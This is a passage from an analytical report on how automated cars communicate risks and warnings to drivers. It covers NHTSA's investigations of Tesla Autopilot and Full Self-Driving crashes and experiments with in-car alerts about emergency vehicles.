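People who had heard about the risks reacted to the errors about as strongly as everyone else. The result was different in Kraus's experiment, where the warning was about a particular malfunction. People can learn from an accident rate that something may go wrong, but it doesn't help them make sense of a car that is stuck at some traffic cones. The experiments also differed in other ways, notably in that Kraus's car handled its malfunction well.

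Avetisyan and colleagues also examined whether emotions explained the loss of trust. Errors made people feel less confident, more anxious and more hostile. In separate analyses, lower confidence accounted for 47 per cent of the effect of errors on trust, anxiety for 18 per cent and hostility for 11 per cent. The confidence figure is hard to interpret because the researchers measured confidence with words such as "confident" and "secure", which most people would also use to describe trust. People rated their emotions and their trust after the same video, so the analysis cannot show that the emotions came first. The anxiety finding is more informative, and suggests that a car should explain a problem calmly as well as accurately.

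### How much a car should disclose

If a car discloses too little, its driver can judge it only by her own experience. Most of that experience will be good, and drivers in Ebinger's study regained their trust within minutes even after bad experiences. Vague explanations also make it harder to tell a car with poor perception from one with good perception.

Too much disclosure can cause two problems that need different remedies. Drivers who hear about every small mistake can lose faith in the car and stop using it, which is called undertrust. Drivers who hear too many warnings can start ignoring them while leaving the automation on, so they lose the protection the warnings were meant to provide. Reassurance might help with undertrust, but it would make the second problem worse.

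The evidence is stronger for undertrust than for indifference. Kaufman's viewers and Omeiza's passengers both reacted badly to frequent errors, at least in their ratings. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show drivers becoming indifferent. But the base-rate example suggests that indifference could be the more common problem on real roads, where a driver may get dozens of false alarms before her first correct warning.

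It makes sense for the car to disclose only what would change the driver's actions. She should look up if it misses a pedestrian or can't read a traffic light, but not if it mistakes a van for a car. After an unexplained swerve, she needs to know whether the cause is still there. If the car can't tell, it should say so, because she will probably assume after a few minutes without incident that the problem has gone.

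The balance between misses and false alarms also depends on the level of automation. At Level 3, a miss is particularly dangerous because the driver may be looking away, and people who have had an early notice may still wait for a second one. This favours a lenient threshold for early notices and a stricter one for takeover requests. At Level 2, drivers should be watching anyway, so a false alarm mainly annoys them.

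## Crashes with stopped emergency vehicles, and what the drivers had been warned of

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas hit vehicles at scenes where emergency crews were already at work. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes with markers such as flashing lights, flares, cones and an illuminated arrow board. In every case, Autopilot or its cruise control was on as the Tesla approached.

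In the earliest crash on the list, a Tesla ran into the back of a parked fire engine in Culver City, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that investigates accidents, found that the driver had relied too much on Autopilot, according to *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot*, by the law firm Babst Calland.

### The last seconds before impact

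In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage. By then it was examining 16 crashes, having added six and dropped one in which the Tesla hit a vehicle parked out of traffic with no lights on. All 16 happened on controlled-access highways. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) gives several findings about them, some of which cover only some of the crashes.

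| Finding | Crashes it covers |
|---|---|
| The scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds before impact | Those with video (number not stated) |
| No driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact | 11 with forensic data |
| The car registered the driver's hands on the wheel before impact | All of the same 11 |
| The car gave no alert about the driver's engagement "until the last minute" | 9 of the 11 |
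| The car gave no such alert at all during the final use of Autopilot | 4 of those 9 |
| A collision warning came immediately before impact | Most of the 16 |
| Automatic emergency braking intervened | About half of the 16 |

At an assumed speed of 110 km/h, a car covers 244 metres in eight seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 104 metres to stop, so she can stop in time. Two seconds before impact, the car is 61 metres away and needs 58 metres to brake to a stop, so she has to be pressing the pedal already. The data do not rule out a reaction in the last two seconds, but at that speed it would have come too late to avoid the crash by braking.

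Taken literally, NHTSA's wording about alerts implies that five cars gave their first alert in the last minute before the crash. But NHTSA also writes that only two drivers of the cars with log data received an alert in the five minutes before the crash. If both statements describe the same 11 cars, nine of them probably gave no alert during those five minutes. On either reading, most of these drivers had not ignored a long series of prompts.

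Most of the cars in these crashes gave a collision warning, but only just before impact. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the crash, too late for the driver to respond. Press accounts could give a different impression, such as Fortune's (2022) report that many drivers were not acting to avoid crashes "despite warnings from the vehicle".

### Why a car can miss a fire engine

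People easily notice an emergency vehicle with flashing lights, and they know that flares and cones mean a closed lane. A driver-assistance system has to detect the vehicle, identify it as being in the car's path and trigger braking, and it can fail at any of these steps.

Adaptive cruise control mainly follows moving traffic. Its radar measures how fast the distance to an object is shrinking. A parked fire engine approaches at the car's own speed, and so do bridges, road signs and crash barriers. From far away, the radar may not be able to tell whether a stationary object is in the lane, beside it or above it. Braking for every such object would mean constant needless braking, so designers often make the system discount stationary objects unless other evidence confirms that they are in the way. They accept that the system will miss more real obstacles as a result.

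A camera-based system has to recognise an obstacle from its appearance. Software trained mainly on images of the backs of moving vehicles may have trouble recognising a fire engine parked at an angle across half a lane. Flashing lights can also dazzle the camera or make the vehicle look different from one frame to the next. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* mentions flashing lights, flares and unusual road layouts as possible difficulties for camera-based systems.

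NHTSA has not published a technical cause for each of the 16 crashes. Eleven of them happened by April 2021, before Tesla began dropping radar to rely on cameras alone, so the loss of radar can't explain those. Tesla released software updates intended to improve detection of emergency lights in low light, and NHTSA asked the company for information about these updates in October 2021.

### The manual, the prompts and the collision alarm

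Drivers had been told they were responsible for watching the road, and the owner's manual listed conditions in which Autopilot might not work properly. In 2022 NHTSA examined the role of such conditions in a wider set of 191 crashes. It excluded 85 because of outside factors, such as another vehicle's actions, or inconclusive evidence. In about a quarter of the remaining 106, the main factor seemed to be that the driver was using the system where, according to the manual, it might have limitations, such as on smaller roads or in rain, snow or ice. In about half, the driver did not intervene when necessary or did so ineffectively.

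The 16 crashes at emergency scenes all happened on the type of highway where drivers would expect Autopilot to work, so the manual's caution about smaller roads could not have helped. Drivers also could not have learned from a general warning about stationary vehicles that a fire engine was around the next bend, or that the car had failed to detect it.

Autopilot also used on-screen prompts and chimes to get drivers to show that they were engaged, mainly by keeping their hands on the wheel. These prompts depended on what the driver was doing, not on what was ahead, so a driver with her hands on the wheel could approach a closed lane without receiving one. Detailed log data existed for 43 of the 106 crashes, and in 37 of those the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash.

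The prompts relied on only one sign of attention, whether the driver was holding the wheel. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a message, or while watching the road and assuming that the car will brake, as instructed drivers did in Victor's test-track experiment. The crash data usually don't show which of these the driver was doing, although the two kinds of driver need different warnings. A prompt to look up might help a driver who is reading, but one who is already watching the road needs to know that the car isn't going to stop.

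The collision warning was the only message these drivers received about the vehicle ahead, and it came too late. A more useful warning would have come several seconds earlier and mentioned the blocked lane. But a car that has not detected a fire engine can warn of it only if the information comes from outside, for example from the fire engine itself.

### What NHTSA concluded from 956 crashes

By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489 because, for example, the evidence was insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups:

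- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. This group includes the crashes at emergency scenes.
- In 145, the car lost grip and left the road, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering.

Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes killed a total of 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) analyses 143 of the frontal crashes in more detail. For 109 of them, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

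| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. In the other 50, the driver had less, and some of those crashes might have happened even to an attentive driver, though NHTSA notes that quick action could have made them less severe. These counts are better evidence than the eight-second average, which could combine a few very long times with several very short ones.

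Investigators could also establish how the driver responded in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all in 82 per cent of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78 per cent. In March 2023, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot at highway speed seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the child, and could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

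The crashes after the steering switched off involved a different problem with warnings. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autopilot stopped steering but its cruise control stayed on. This left the driver steering, perhaps without knowing it. In the detailed analysis, 43 of 55 such crashes happened less than five seconds after the steering switched off.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. The others it tested let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed lane centring automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched off its steering, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving. NHTSA objected to the name too, because "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors used words such as "assist". The comparison supports NHTSA's view that the design encouraged overtrust,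 but it does not measure how much the name or the steering increased drivers' trust.

### Who is responsible, and the 2023 recall

Tesla and NHTSA agree that a driver must supervise Autopilot, but NHTSA argues that misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. In its view, Tesla combined a capable system with weak checks on the driver's attention. NHTSA says this left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do, which describes poor calibration.

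On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, acknowledging in its notice that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA says its analysis aligns with this conclusion. According to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024), Tesla also made clear in the notice that it did not accept NHTSA's findings.

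The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes its five parts:

- Drivers could choose a new way of switching Autopilot on. If they then accidentally overrode the steering, the cruise control would switch off too, and the car would slow noticeably.
- The car checked attention more strictly when approaching traffic controls away from highways.
- It also monitored the driver more closely just after she switched Autopilot on.
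- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose access to Autopilot for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, notices about attention became larger and moved higher up the screen.

These changes could get more drivers to look at the road, but none of them warned of a stationary vehicle ahead.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall on the day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental steering override. The update therefore did not prevent every crash of these kinds, but the count does not show whether it made them rarer.

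The agency's own tests give more specific reasons for doubt. When testers covered the camera inside the car, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. They also found that drivers could, while driving, turn off the new way of starting Autopilot. It was off by default in cars already on the road, so the owners most likely to be confused about the steering would have to find the setting first. NHTSA does not appear to have closed this inquiry.

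### Full Self-Driving in fog, dust and glare

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also works on city streets but is still a driver-assistance system. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating crashes that happened in poor visibility with the system on. By March 2026 it had identified nine, including one that killed a pedestrian, and had upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. This covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA (2026) wants to determine whether the car can detect that its vision has deteriorated and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond".

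Tesla's system relies on cameras, which can fail to detect the road in fog, dust or glare. Other companies add radar or lidar. Jalopnik quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that radar made the combined signal noisier once the cameras were good enough, and that people drive with their eyes. When Tesla dropped radar, it introduced software to detect poor camera visibility. This software, used on real roads, is similar to the uncertainty displays that researchers have mostly tested with scripted signals.

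According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each the car also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These are preliminary findings about a small number of crashes, and NHTSA still calls the defect "alleged".

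Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reported that it may have prevented three. That is a stronger claim, because an earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it, by reducing the speed of impact. Even if the update had prevented three crashes, the other six would still have happened.

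#### How the warning lost its chime

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter sent to Tesla in July 2026. NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers.

The change appears to have made the warning easier to miss, since drivers in the experiment by Yoon and others responded most slowly to a visual signal alone. Tesla may have had a defensible reason, such as too many needless alerts. In that case, better detection would have addressed the cause, while a quieter alert also weakens the correct warnings.

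NHTSA also asked Tesla to break the warning process into intervals, from when a fog bank or dust cloud comes into view to when the system switches off. An example with invented numbers shows why each interval matters. Dust becomes visible ten seconds before a crash. The car takes six seconds to detect the reduced visibility and another second to alert the driver, leaving her three seconds to respond. The average takeover time in Zhang's analysis was 2.72 seconds, so she would start to brake or steer only about a quarter of a second before the crash.

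A driver may see fog without trusting the car any less, as in Kunze's heartbeat experiment. Glare can be harder to judge, because a driver wearing sunglasses may see the road well even when glare obscures the camera's image. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired the system, or that it was their job to intervene.

#### Small print and public claims

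Tesla's public statements also shape what drivers expect before they set off. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 examples and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla's website says the system "Drives for You", with a footnote in smaller print that the driver must actively supervise it. When someone posted that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's account on X said the system could drive in whiteout conditions.

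A driver who has seen both the posts and the footnote has received conflicting information. The posts name the conditions in which the system supposedly works, while the footnote gives only a general instruction to supervise. The posts may well be easier to remember because they are more specific, but nobody has shown that they influenced the drivers who crashed.

NHTSA also asked Tesla how well its customers' understanding of the system in poor visibility matches what the system can do. Researchers on calibrated trust ask the same question, and a manufacturer with millions of drivers could answer it on a far larger scale than a simulator study. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer most of NHTSA's questions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it until 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including the requests for the full list of alerts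 and the details of individual crashes.

### What crash reports cannot show

Crash reports leave out the drivers who took over successfully. Suppose 10,000 people using a Level 2 system approach a closed lane, 9,990 brake in time and ten don't brake at all. Investigators who examine the ten crashes will find that no driver braked. They would find the same if only 5,000 had braked in time, although the system and its warnings would then be far more dangerous. So the finding that nobody took evasive action in 11 crashes doesn't show how often warned drivers act, and nine crashes with missing or late visibility alerts don't show how often the alerts work.

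The number of crashes also means little without the distance driven. If crashes fell by half after a software update, the update might have helped, or people might have used the system half as much. In 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without Autopilot, and with and without the recall update. Any comparison using those figures would still have to account for differences in roads and weather, because drivers use Autopilot mostly where driving is easy.

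The crash count is incomplete. Tesla's automatic reports mostly cover crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags go off in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. A car may also fail to send a report if it has no mobile signal or the crash breaks its antenna. For Full Self-Driving, Tesla told NHTSA that problems with its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may be more than nine such crashes. Other manufacturers rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so comparing companies by their totals is risky. NHTSA therefore based its case against Autopilot largely on how avoidable the individual crashes were.

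On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, although the car's logs could show this. The logs might also show whether the car had tried to wake him.

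The public may never see such details. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal US crashes in which one of Tesla's systems was reportedly on. They also questioned how much anyone can learn from partly redacted federal records.

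## Designing alerts for emergency vehicles

An alert that reads only "emergency vehicle nearby" doesn't tell a driver how to respond. She has to slow down for a fire engine parked across a motorway lane, and stop or change lanes before she reaches it. If an ambulance is coming up from behind, she has to make room for it, usually by moving to the side.

| | Stopped ahead | Approaching from behind |
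|---|---|---|
| **What the driver should do** | Slow down, then stop or change lanes | Move aside and slow down |
| **How fast the gap closes** | At her own speed | At the difference between the two speeds |
| **What braking does** | Gives her more time | Brings the ambulance to her sooner |
| **What happens if she does nothing** | She may crash into the scene | The ambulance loses time or has to overtake in a risky place |

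Most experiments on these alerts involve a moving emergency vehicle, but the Teslas in NHTSA's first investigation hit vehicles at scenes where crews were already working. Those drivers needed an alert about an emergency scene ahead, which researchers have tested less.

### Sirens, lights and radio messages

Drivers normally learn about an emergency vehicle from its siren and lights. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Response to Emergency Vehicles When Driving in a Mixed Vehicle Fleet* (2024) lists things that make a siren harder to hear, including trees, buildings, background noise, the car's insulation and its radio. Louder sirens would disturb neighbourhoods and could damage ambulance crews' hearing. Lights work only if the driver can see them, and she has to look in the mirror to see an ambulance behind her.

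Emergency vehicles can warn drivers by radio. Ordinary traffic announcements reach too many people, because few listeners are on the ambulance's route. Engineers in Sweden have instead put a small FM transmitter in the emergency vehicle itself. It interrupts the radios of cars just ahead, usually 10 to 15 seconds before the vehicle passes, and most cars need no new equipment to receive it. Other systems send alerts through the car's own data connection. *Major milestone for life saving technology*, from South East Coast Ambulance Service in England, reports that Škoda has introduced such alerts in its cars and that the system is active in the UK and the Netherlands.

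*A VANET-based Emergency Vehicle Warning System*, a 2009 design for cars that exchange radio messages directly, lets an emergency vehicle keep sending warnings after it stops at an accident. An earlier European project had built separate applications for clearing a path ("Blue Wave") and protecting an accident scene ("Virtual Cone"). A virtual cone could warn a driver whose car had failed to recognise a parked fire engine, since the warning does not depend on the car's camera. The position must be accurate, however, because an error of a few metres could put the fire engine in the wrong lane, and a larger one could put it on the opposite carriageway.

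The system also has to select which drivers to alert. The Flemish specification in Mobilidata's *UC 24* does not use the emergency vehicle's route, so an ambulance about to turn off could still trigger alerts for drivers further along the road. When several emergency vehicles are on their way, the system sends several notifications, and the company that runs the driver's app chooses which takes priority.

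### The Swedish experiments

*In-Car Warnings of Emergency Vehicles Approaching* (Lidestam, Thorslund and colleagues, 2020) tested the Swedish Emergency Vehicle Approaching (EVA) messages in a simulator with 90 drivers, all of whom drove manually.

The larger experiment had 68 drivers aged 20 to 30. The researchers made the ambulance hard to notice by using a hilly, winding road, playing music and putting a car and a delivery van close behind the driver. They also told the drivers to imagine they were late for a meeting but would lose their licence if they broke the speed limit. Fourteen seconds before the ambulance was due to pass, 35 of the drivers saw a dashboard warning and heard a voice announce an emergency vehicle and ask them to give way. The other 33 received no message.

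| | With the message | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moved over for the ambulance | 31 of 35 | 13 of 33 |
| Average distance to the ambulance when they moved over | 84 metres | 23 metres |
| Average speed as it passed | 31 km/h | 72 km/h |
| Average distance from the road's centre line as it passed | 4.22 metres | 2.56 metres |

The widely quoted figure of 64.8 per cent comes from the last row. USDOT's *Simulation Study Found 64.8 Percent More Lateral Space Provided* (2025), an official US summary, mentions 90 participants, but the figure is based on these 68. It refers to the increase in distance from the centre line, not the gap between the two vehicles. It is clearer to say that drivers with the message were 1.66 metres further over. The distances in the second row exclude drivers who never moved over, including 20 of the 33 without the message.

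The message both announced the ambulance and told drivers what to do. In the group that did not get the message, eight people did not notice the ambulance until it had passed. That leaves about 12 who noticed it but stayed where they were, and most of the group said they had not known whether to give way. The instruction may therefore have mattered as much as the announcement, but no group received only one of them.

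The smaller experiment, with 22 drivers, used an open road where drivers could see the ambulance from far away. The ambulance passed each driver three times, twice with a message and once without. The message still made drivers move over earlier, although it did not change their speed or position as the ambulance passed. Drivers who had already received two messages moved over about as early when the third ambulance came without one, so they had learned what to do, at least for the rest of a half-hour drive.

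A first alert does not always work this well. *Final Report EVA*, from the Swedish traffic safety research centre SAFER, describes an earlier study in which drivers with the alert moved over faster than drivers without it only after experiencing it once. SAFER's project examined whether introducing drivers to the system affects this learning. The experiment with 68 drivers may have had a different result because its message was worded differently, or because those young drivers knew so little about giving way.

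### A blue light inside the car

Lidestam, Lindblad and colleagues (2024) tried to prepare drivers more gently in *Augmented emergency lighting as a soft early warning*. The car's interior lights began to flash blue 30 seconds before an emergency vehicle caught up, and grew brighter as it came closer. A spoken message and a text message on the dashboard followed 14 seconds before the vehicle caught up. The 61 participants received the light and the messages, the messages alone, or no alert.

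Both groups with alerts were much more likely to slow down and pull over than the group without. These were experienced drivers, which suggests that the message does more than remind beginners of a rule they have forgotten. Adding the light made no significant difference to people's driving, though those who had it generally liked it and thought the timing was good.

The light may have had little room to improve on the message, which already worked well for people who were watching the road. It could be more useful in an automated car, where a driver reading a phone can notice a flashing cabin without looking up, but this experiment did not test that situation.

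### How much notice to give

Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz (2024), in *Optimizing Timing for Emergency Vehicle Approaching Warnings*, compared questionnaires from five simulator studies, again of people driving manually, to find the best timing. In four of the studies, participants received warnings 12, 15 or 20 seconds ahead. Those given 12 seconds trusted the warning less than those given 15 or 20. Those given 20 seconds were more likely than the other groups to say the warning had improved their driving. Stress did not differ significantly between the groups.

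In the fifth study, the cabin-light experiment, the researchers asked 20 people who had received only the message what they thought of its timing. Sixty per cent were satisfied with 14 seconds, 35 per cent wanted the message earlier and 5 per cent wanted it later. Weibull and colleagues conclude that 15 to 20 seconds could be suitable.

This is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence for it is weak. The groups differed in driving situation as well as in how much notice they had. Everyone with 12 seconds was approaching a city junction, and some of those with 15 seconds had been warned of an accident on a motorway exit, not of an emergency vehicle. The answers are also opinions, and nobody in the comparison had more than 20 seconds, so the studies cannot show where extra notice stops helping.

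#### Why a fixed distance is a poor trigger

Several earlier systems gave the warning at a fixed distance. The notice that this provides depends on the closing speed:

notice = distance / closing speed

The closing speed is the driver's speed if the emergency vehicle has stopped ahead, or the emergency vehicle's speed minus the driver's if it is coming from behind.

| Closing speed | Notice from a 300-metre trigger | Distance needed for 15 to 20 seconds |
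|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 60 seconds | 75 to 100 metres |
| 15 m/s | 20 seconds | 225 to 300 metres |
| 30 m/s | 10 seconds | 450 to 600 metres |

If an alert triggers when an emergency vehicle is 300 metres away, the driver's notice depends on the closing speed. At 5 m/s she would wait a minute for an ambulance and might decide that the warning was false. At 30 m/s she would have ten seconds. A car doing 108 km/h towards a parked fire engine closes at this speed, so the 300-metre trigger gives the least notice where a crash would be worst.

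Weibull and colleagues therefore recommend triggering the alert based on how soon the emergency vehicle will reach the driver. The system needs both vehicles' speeds to estimate this, and it has to keep updating the estimate because the driver's response changes it. If an ambulance is 300 metres behind at 30 m/s and the driver is doing 15 m/s, it will reach her in 20 seconds. If she could stop instantly, it would reach her in ten. A driver who brakes before she has found somewhere to pull in leaves herself less time to do so, so an alert for a vehicle behind should tell her to move aside and to slow down only as she does so.

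### Tests in automated cars

FHWA's report describes the most direct test. Its 96 participants drove a simulator on a two-lane road, half manually and half with Level 2 automation. They were third in a line of four vehicles when an emergency vehicle approached from behind. Half of each group received an alert, which was a sound and a message on the centre console. The emergency vehicle was only 10 mph faster than the traffic, so by the distances in the report, the alert came between 36 and 68 seconds before the emergency vehicle would have caught up. The larger Swedish experiment gave 14 seconds' notice, and the smaller one gave 50.

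The alert raised the share of people who pulled over from 69% (33 of 48) to 90% (43 of 48). FHWA describes this as making people 3.5 times more likely to pull over, but that figure comes from a method that compares odds. Fewer people pulled over in Level 2 cars (35 of 48) than in manual cars (41 of 48), though this difference could be due to chance. The report does not give separate alert results for Level 2 and manual cars, so it does not show how much the alert helped Level 2 drivers.

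Among the drivers who did not pull over, the 13 using Level 2 automation stayed nearer the middle of the lane than the seven driving manually. The automatic steering may have held them there. If so, a Level 2 car should not resist when the driver steers to the side after an alert.

In some drives, one or all of the other cars in the line also received the alert and pulled over early. Level 2 drivers with an alert slowed down much sooner in these drives than when the surrounding cars carried on. A driver who receives an alert while everyone around her keeps going has reason to doubt it, and the first owners of connected cars will usually be in that position.

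The alert also reduced the time people spent looking at the road by about 7 per cent as the emergency vehicle approached and passed. There were no crashes, but glancing at the console would be more dangerous if a fire engine were parked ahead. In that situation, the message should be audible or appear near the driver's line of sight.

Automated cars can also receive the message themselves. In *Emergency Vehicle Approaching Warning System Impacts on Driver Response & EV Performance*, Bhattacharyya, Johansson and colleagues (2026) found that both human drivers and automated vehicles began to respond further from the emergency vehicle when warned. The human drivers also braked less sharply. The researchers then put these responses into a traffic simulation. In heavy traffic, the emergency vehicle often slowed to 70 or 75 km/h without warnings but stayed close to its limit of 80 km/h with them.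 The gains were near zero when few vehicles had the technology. The researchers assumed in the simulation that drivers do not react to what the vehicles around them do, which conflicts with FHWA's results.

Neither project tested a handover with a driver who was allowed to look away from the road. Some takeover experiments include an emergency vehicle among other hazards. In *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020), one of the eight events was a police vehicle on the shoulder. Participants were doing a memory task and had four or seven seconds' notice, and the next lane never had traffic going their way. A radio message could give several times as much notice.

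### What changes when the car is driving

A driver who is looking away needs more warning. In the experiment with 68 manual drivers, those who moved over after the message did so when the ambulance was an average of 84 metres behind. At the speeds in the simulation, this was at most about seven seconds before it reached them, so they had used roughly half of their 14 seconds. A Level 3 driver also has to put down her phone and take control. If she took the average 2.72 seconds to do this, she would have about four seconds to spare, but if she took 6.7 seconds, like the slowest driver in Melcher's experiment, she would have almost none. This estimate counts some seconds twice, because the manual drivers also needed time to take in the message, but it favours a warning of 20 seconds over one of 14 at Level 3.

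FHWA expects that many Level 3 systems will be unable to respond to emergency vehicles. For these cars, a radio message may be most useful for starting the takeover request earlier. At Level 2, the driver cannot rely on the car to detect an emergency vehicle or warn her, so the message has to reach her directly.

#### When the car may misread the scene

Emergency vehicles also make other traffic behave unusually. Cars stop at odd angles or squeeze towards the edge of the road, and an ambulance may cross a red light. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated seven such situations and tested software that detects vehicles, predicts their paths or judges the risk in a video. Detection was worst where traffic was clearing a path, and prediction was worst where the emergency vehicle crossed a junction against a signal or stop sign. On average, none of the trained prediction models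 did better than assuming that every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction. Of five models that judged risk from video, the most accurate overall identified no near misses or collisions.

These results show that the scenes are difficult, but they don't measure how often a production car would get them wrong. The simulated sensors were on the emergency vehicle, and the researchers did not retrain the models for these scenes. The detection and prediction tests also used only one recording of each situation.

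A car that misreads the scene may also misjudge whether it can handle it. A radio message gives the car a second source to check against. If the message reports a fire engine in the lane and the camera shows an empty road, the car has good reason to slow down and ask the driver to take over. Letting the camera cancel the alert would be unwise, because the alert is meant to cover cases where the camera misses the fire engine.

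#### Saying whether the car will cope

An ambulance can broadcast its location, but its message can't include whether a person or a computer is driving each car that receives it, so the car has to add that to the alert. "Emergency vehicle approaching" is enough for a manual driver who knows the rules, but a driver with the automation on also needs to know whether she or the car is supposed to move out of the way.

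An alert that doesn't indicate whether the car will respond could be dangerous when the fire engine is ahead. A driver who reads "fire engine ahead" will probably assume that the car is going to stop for it, but the car may only be displaying the message. In Victor's test-track experiment, people hit an obstacle they could see because they expected the car to deal with it, and such an alert might strengthen that expectation.

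Nobody appears to have tested alerts that make the division of work explicit. They might read like this:

| Situation | Possible alert |
|---|---|
| Level 2, ambulance behind | "Ambulance behind. Steer to the right." |
| Level 3, the car cannot make room | "Ambulance behind. Take over and move right." |
| Level 3 or 4, the car can make room | "Ambulance behind. The car is moving over." |
| Level 2, fire engine known only from its radio message | "Fire engine in your lane. Brake now. The car may not stop." |

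The third alert is justified only if the car has found a space and started the manoeuvre. If the system is uncertain whether it can do so, it should prompt the driver to take over while she still has time to act, even though the car could sometimes have managed without her.

### Explaining before the car acts

An explanation can still affect how people feel when the car does the manoeuvre itself. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, had 32 people ride in a simulated Level 4 car. The car made unexpected but reasonable manoeuvres in response to police vehicles, obstacles and changes of route. In one drive it explained its actions seven seconds beforehand, for example "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping." In another it explained them within a second after acting. In the third it gave no explanation, and in the fourth it asked for permission.

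People rated their trust highest when the explanation came before the action. The average trust rating for the two drives with explanations before or after the action was not significantly higher than for the drive without one, so explaining afterwards seems to have achieved little. Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly. Asking for permission produced lower trust ratings than simply explaining beforehand, and made the car seem less intelligent. But when participants ranked the four drives by trust, asking for permission and explaining beforehand ranked about equally.

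The comparison is flawed because each drive had its own set of events. The police vehicle was approaching in the drive with early explanations and the one with requests for permission, but was stopped on the shoulder in the other two. People may have trusted the car more in one drive partly because they preferred how it handled an approaching police car, or because the other events in that drive were easier to accept.

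The car also handled every event correctly, and nobody had to take over. The experiment therefore supports using early explanations to raise trust in a car that works properly, but it didn't test whether they help people recognise a failure. They could, because a driver who is told "Stopping" seven seconds ahead can check whether the car is slowing down, and has a reason to brake if it isn't.

### Cars without a driver

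In a driverless taxi, nobody on board can respond to an alert, so the car has to make room itself, with help from remote staff or police officers and firefighters at the scene.

In August 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. Cruise said its car had identified the fire engine almost as soon as it came into view, but had trouble predicting its path because the fire engine was in the oncoming lane to get round a red light. The prediction models in Zhu and colleagues' simulation performed worst in situations much like this one.

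Remote staff can help with a stationary car, but one team has to serve many vehicles. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. Waymo wrote that its cars had sent its staff so many confirmation requests that some replies were delayed. A large emergency could also produce many requests at once, when fire crews most need clear streets.

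California's Assembly Bill 1777, whose main requirements took effect in July 2026, gives first responders some of the control they would otherwise have through a driver. Operators must provide an emergency telephone line and a way for responders beside the car to talk to remote staff. Emergency officials can also send an operator an electronic notice to clear or avoid an area, and the operator then has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so.

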